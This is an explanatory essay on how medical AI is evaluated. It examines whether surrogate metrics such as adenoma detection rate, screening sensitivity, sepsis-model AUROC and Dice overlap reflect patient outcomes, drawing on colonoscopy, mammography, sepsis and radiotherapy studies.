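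Researchers have tested AI for colonoscopy more thoroughly than almost any other medical AI. The software analyses the video during the examination and marks possible polyps for the doctor to inspect. The usual metric is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. A higher rate is supposed to mean fewer bowel cancers later.

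Good evidence supports that link when the rate is used to compare doctors. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (2026) describes a large study in which patients whose doctor had a rate below 20% were 10 to 12 times as likely to develop cancer before their next scheduled examination. In another study, each extra percentage point in the rate was associated with a 3% lower risk.

AI raises the rate by about eight points. If every point prevented 3% of these cancers, eight points would prevent about 22% of them (1 − 0.97⁸). The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) summarises the results of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (2025):

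| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with at least one advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a non-neoplastic (not precancerous) polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer. Doctors using AI found 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy but only 0.01 more advanced ones, so roughly one in twenty of the extra adenomas was advanced. The detection rate doesn't reflect this difference, because a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with a large one.

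Eight points from AI may also be worth less than eight points from a better doctor because of how adenomas are missed. *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT*, the plan for a British trial, explains that doctors miss adenomas because part of the bowel lining never comes into view or because they overlook something visible. The software can help only with the second problem. A doctor with a high detection rate may also be better at exposing the whole lining and removing polyps completely, and those skills could account for much of the difference in cancer rates between doctors' patients.

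However, according to the same protocol, small, flat adenomas are over-represented among the growths doctors miss, and missed growths can lead to cancer. Finding more of these adenomas might therefore prevent some cancers, even if most would have stayed harmless.

None of the 44 trials measured cancer or deaths, so researchers simulated outcomes for 100,000 people aged 60 to 69. In the simulation, AI reduced bowel cancers over ten years from 82 to 71 per 10,000 people and deaths from 15 to 13, while 635 more people per 10,000 needed follow-up colonoscopies. But the researchers took the relationship between detection rates and cancer from an observational study of doctors, and it is in doubt whether that relationship also holds for AI.

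A direct test would require a trial with about 98,000 people in each group and ten years of follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000.

### Why the colonoscopy panels disagreed

In 2025, three expert panels each reached a different conclusion from largely the same evidence. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, a BMJ guideline (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), weakly recommended against routine use. The ESGE panel weakly recommended AI by 13 votes to 6.

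The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. It accepts the detection rate as "an important surrogate outcome" but rates the evidence on cancer and deaths as very uncertain. Healio (2025) reports that the AGA panel had first proposed a recommendation in favour and dropped it after public comments. The panel noted that most of the rise in the detection rate came from small polyps unlikely to become cancer.

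The panels disagreed more about how to weigh the estimated effects than about the estimates. The BMJ panel described the simulated effect on cancer as little to none, while most of the ESGE panel thought a small and uncertain reduction in cancer was worth the extra follow-up. Both panels had to guess what patients would want because neither had a study that asked patients about this choice. The BMJ panel included three patients, whereas ESGE chose its panel from members with expertise in colonoscopy.

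The simulation implies that about 58 more people would need follow-up for each cancer prevented. In the bowel cancer study described earlier, the median patient accepted thousands of unnecessary colonoscopies to find one more cancer, and many patients might therefore accept this trade-off. But participants in that study were told that the extra cancer would certainly be found, whereas the benefit here depends on an unproven link.

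In March 2026, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) instead allowed hospitals to use six products while researchers gather more evidence. This makes sense only if researchers measure something other than the detection rate. Another trial of adenoma detection, such as the one in high-risk patients covered by Focus Taiwan's *AI helps colonoscopies detect more lesions in high-risk patients* (2026), can show that AI detects more adenomas in a new group but not that it prevents cancer.

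The detection rate may also rise less in everyday use than in trials. *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026) describes real-world results as more variable than trial results and questions whether doctors who already meet the benchmarks gain much. A more useful study might track cancers diagnosed in the first few years after colonoscopy, or at least use the detection of advanced adenomas as its main metric.

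### Mammography before deep learning

Older mammography software shows that a metric can fail well before anyone counts deaths. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. These programs marked suspicious spots for radiologists to check, and early studies showed they could mark cancers that radiologists had missed. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for them, and most American clinics adopted them.

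In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection software and 130,000 that they read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Their sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and their specificity was almost identical.

The early studies mostly measured what the software could mark, but patient outcomes depend on what the radiologist decides after seeing the marks. If most marks are false alarms, a radiologist may learn to dismiss them all, including the correct ones. Lehman and colleagues didn't run a randomised trial, so differences between clinics could have hidden a small benefit, but with this many mammograms they would probably have noticed a large one.

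### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of newer software, measured how radiologists and the AI performed together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

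In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. They matter because screening could have found many of them. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI cut the reading workload by 44%.

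| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the usual system. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The worst plausible result was just inside the limit, but because the interval includes increases, the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

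The higher sensitivity does not prove that patients benefited. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had found the same 6.4 cancers per 1,000 but left the interval cancer rate at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74% to 78%, about two-thirds of the actual gain.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen, and finding them sooner may help those women. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel argues that the results suggest a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. These features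 are encouraging, but slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms can share them.

The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

MASAI is good evidence that hospitals can use AI to reduce radiologists' workload without a large rise in missed cancers, at least in a programme like Sweden's. It can't show whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer, because interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for those deaths. Measuring interval cancers also took much longer than measuring detection. The researchers published early detection figures in 2023 and the interval cancer results in January 2026.

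By then, a newer version of the software had been released. The study of different versions used past mammograms from Norway to compare version 1.7, the one in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, it did so in 44.5% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A developer who tested only on cancers found at screening would have reported a clear improvement without learning that there was none for interval cancers.

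### A widely used sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient record software, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the chosen threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. An alarm that went off at random in 18% of stays would have missed 82%. About one in eight alerts was correct.

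Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the patients whom the model flagged. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time, and this figure may matter most for patients. There were about 38 stays with an alert for each patient whose care the alert could clearly have improved.

Much of the drop in AUROC came from different definitions of sepsis and of when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after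 a clinician had acted.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the model raises an alert at 1 pm, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 3 pm. The alert is two hours early by the formal criteria but an hour too late to help the doctor. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two teams disagreed about the definition. The failure was therefore partly in the reference standard, and a larger test with Epic's definition would not have revealed it.

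Later studies confirmed that the first version was weak. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined results from more than 900,000 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65.

### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at every site. But how good it looked depended heavily on what counted as one prediction and how far ahead the model had to look:

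| What the researchers scored | AUROC at the four sites | Alerts to check per true case |
|---|---|---|
| One result per hospital visit | 0.82 to 0.92 | 4 to 8 |
| Every prediction, for sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 to 0.85 | 21 to 35 |
| Every prediction, for sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 to 0.86 | 24 to 69 |

The first row suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch during their stay, and the other two suit one that wants a nurse to go to the bedside at every alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a larger gap for the same model, with an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay and 0.62 per prediction.

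The headline figures also leave out some patients. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. The researchers set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%, but if the excluded cases counted as missed, Michigan's sensitivity would be about 42%. The threshold needed to reach 60% also ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get very different results.

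Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure deaths. This was a missed opportunity, because all four health systems replaced the first version with the second and otherwise left their alert procedures unchanged. The health systems could have switched in random order, as suggested earlier, and compared deaths.

### Trials of sepsis alerts

Other researchers have randomised whether staff see an alert. Emergency department staff at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, received the Epic sepsis model's alerts for some patients, while alerts for the others were silenced. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes the design, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) gives the results for 598 patients with sepsis. The alerts, which also went to a pharmacist, cut the typical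 time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group typically spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

This trial used the first version of the model, which had the poor AUROC. The model may have worked better at MetroHealth than at Michigan, since its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study. Even so, a hospital that rejected the model over its published AUROC might have given up a real benefit. The trial covered one emergency department and can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of involving a pharmacist.

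The same review describes a trial in Thailand in which a model with an AUROC of 0.93 shortened the typical time to antibiotics only from 50 minutes to 46. The hospital already gave antibiotics quickly, so even a perfect model could have improved its care only a little. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a third trial, in which researchers switched on an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, at different sites in random order. Early treatment was about as common with the alert (39.0%) as without it (38.9%), and the alert did not materially change how many patients went into shock.

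These three trials show that a high AUROC is not enough to produce a large benefit, and that what staff do after an alert can matter a great deal. They can't establish how AUROC relates to patient outcomes, because the hospitals, patients and procedures differed.

Studies without randomisation show more favourable results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies of sepsis alerts, not all of them based on AI, and found that patients in departments with alerts had a 19% lower risk of death. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) reports lower mortality after two emergency departments introduced the COMPOSER model. Nurses passed about 55% of its alerts to doctors, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time, which could explain the lower mortality.

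But hospitals that install an alert often try to improve sepsis care in other ways at the same time. Alerts can also change who gets a diagnosis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 15 die. It then introduces an alert, and staff diagnose 25 additional mild cases, none of whom die. Mortality among patients with sepsis falls from 15% to 12%, a relative drop of 20%, although the same number of people died. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting deaths among everyone who arrives at the hospital, but any effect is then much harder to detect.

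### Overlap scores and radiation dose

For software that outlines tumours, the usual metric is the Dice score, and the closest proxy for patient outcome that researchers can easily calculate is the radiation dose the tumour would receive. Suppose a tumour fills 1,000 voxels and two programs each miss 50 of them without marking any healthy tissue, so both have a Dice score of 0.97. The first misses a thin layer over the whole surface, which still gets the full dose because radiotherapy planners usually add a safety margin of several millimetres around an outline. The second misses a single bulge that extends beyond the margin, so the cancer cells there may survive.

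In 2011, Voet and colleagues planned radiotherapy for neck cancers using automatic outlines on real patients' scans, then calculated the dose that the correct target would receive. Some outlines with high overlap would still have left part of the target seriously underdosed, and the Dice score, which measures overlap, was a poor predictor of which ones would do so. A team choosing outlining software for radiotherapy could run the same check on its own past scans, without waiting years for survival data. The dose is also a surrogate, so the check would not show whether patients would live longer.
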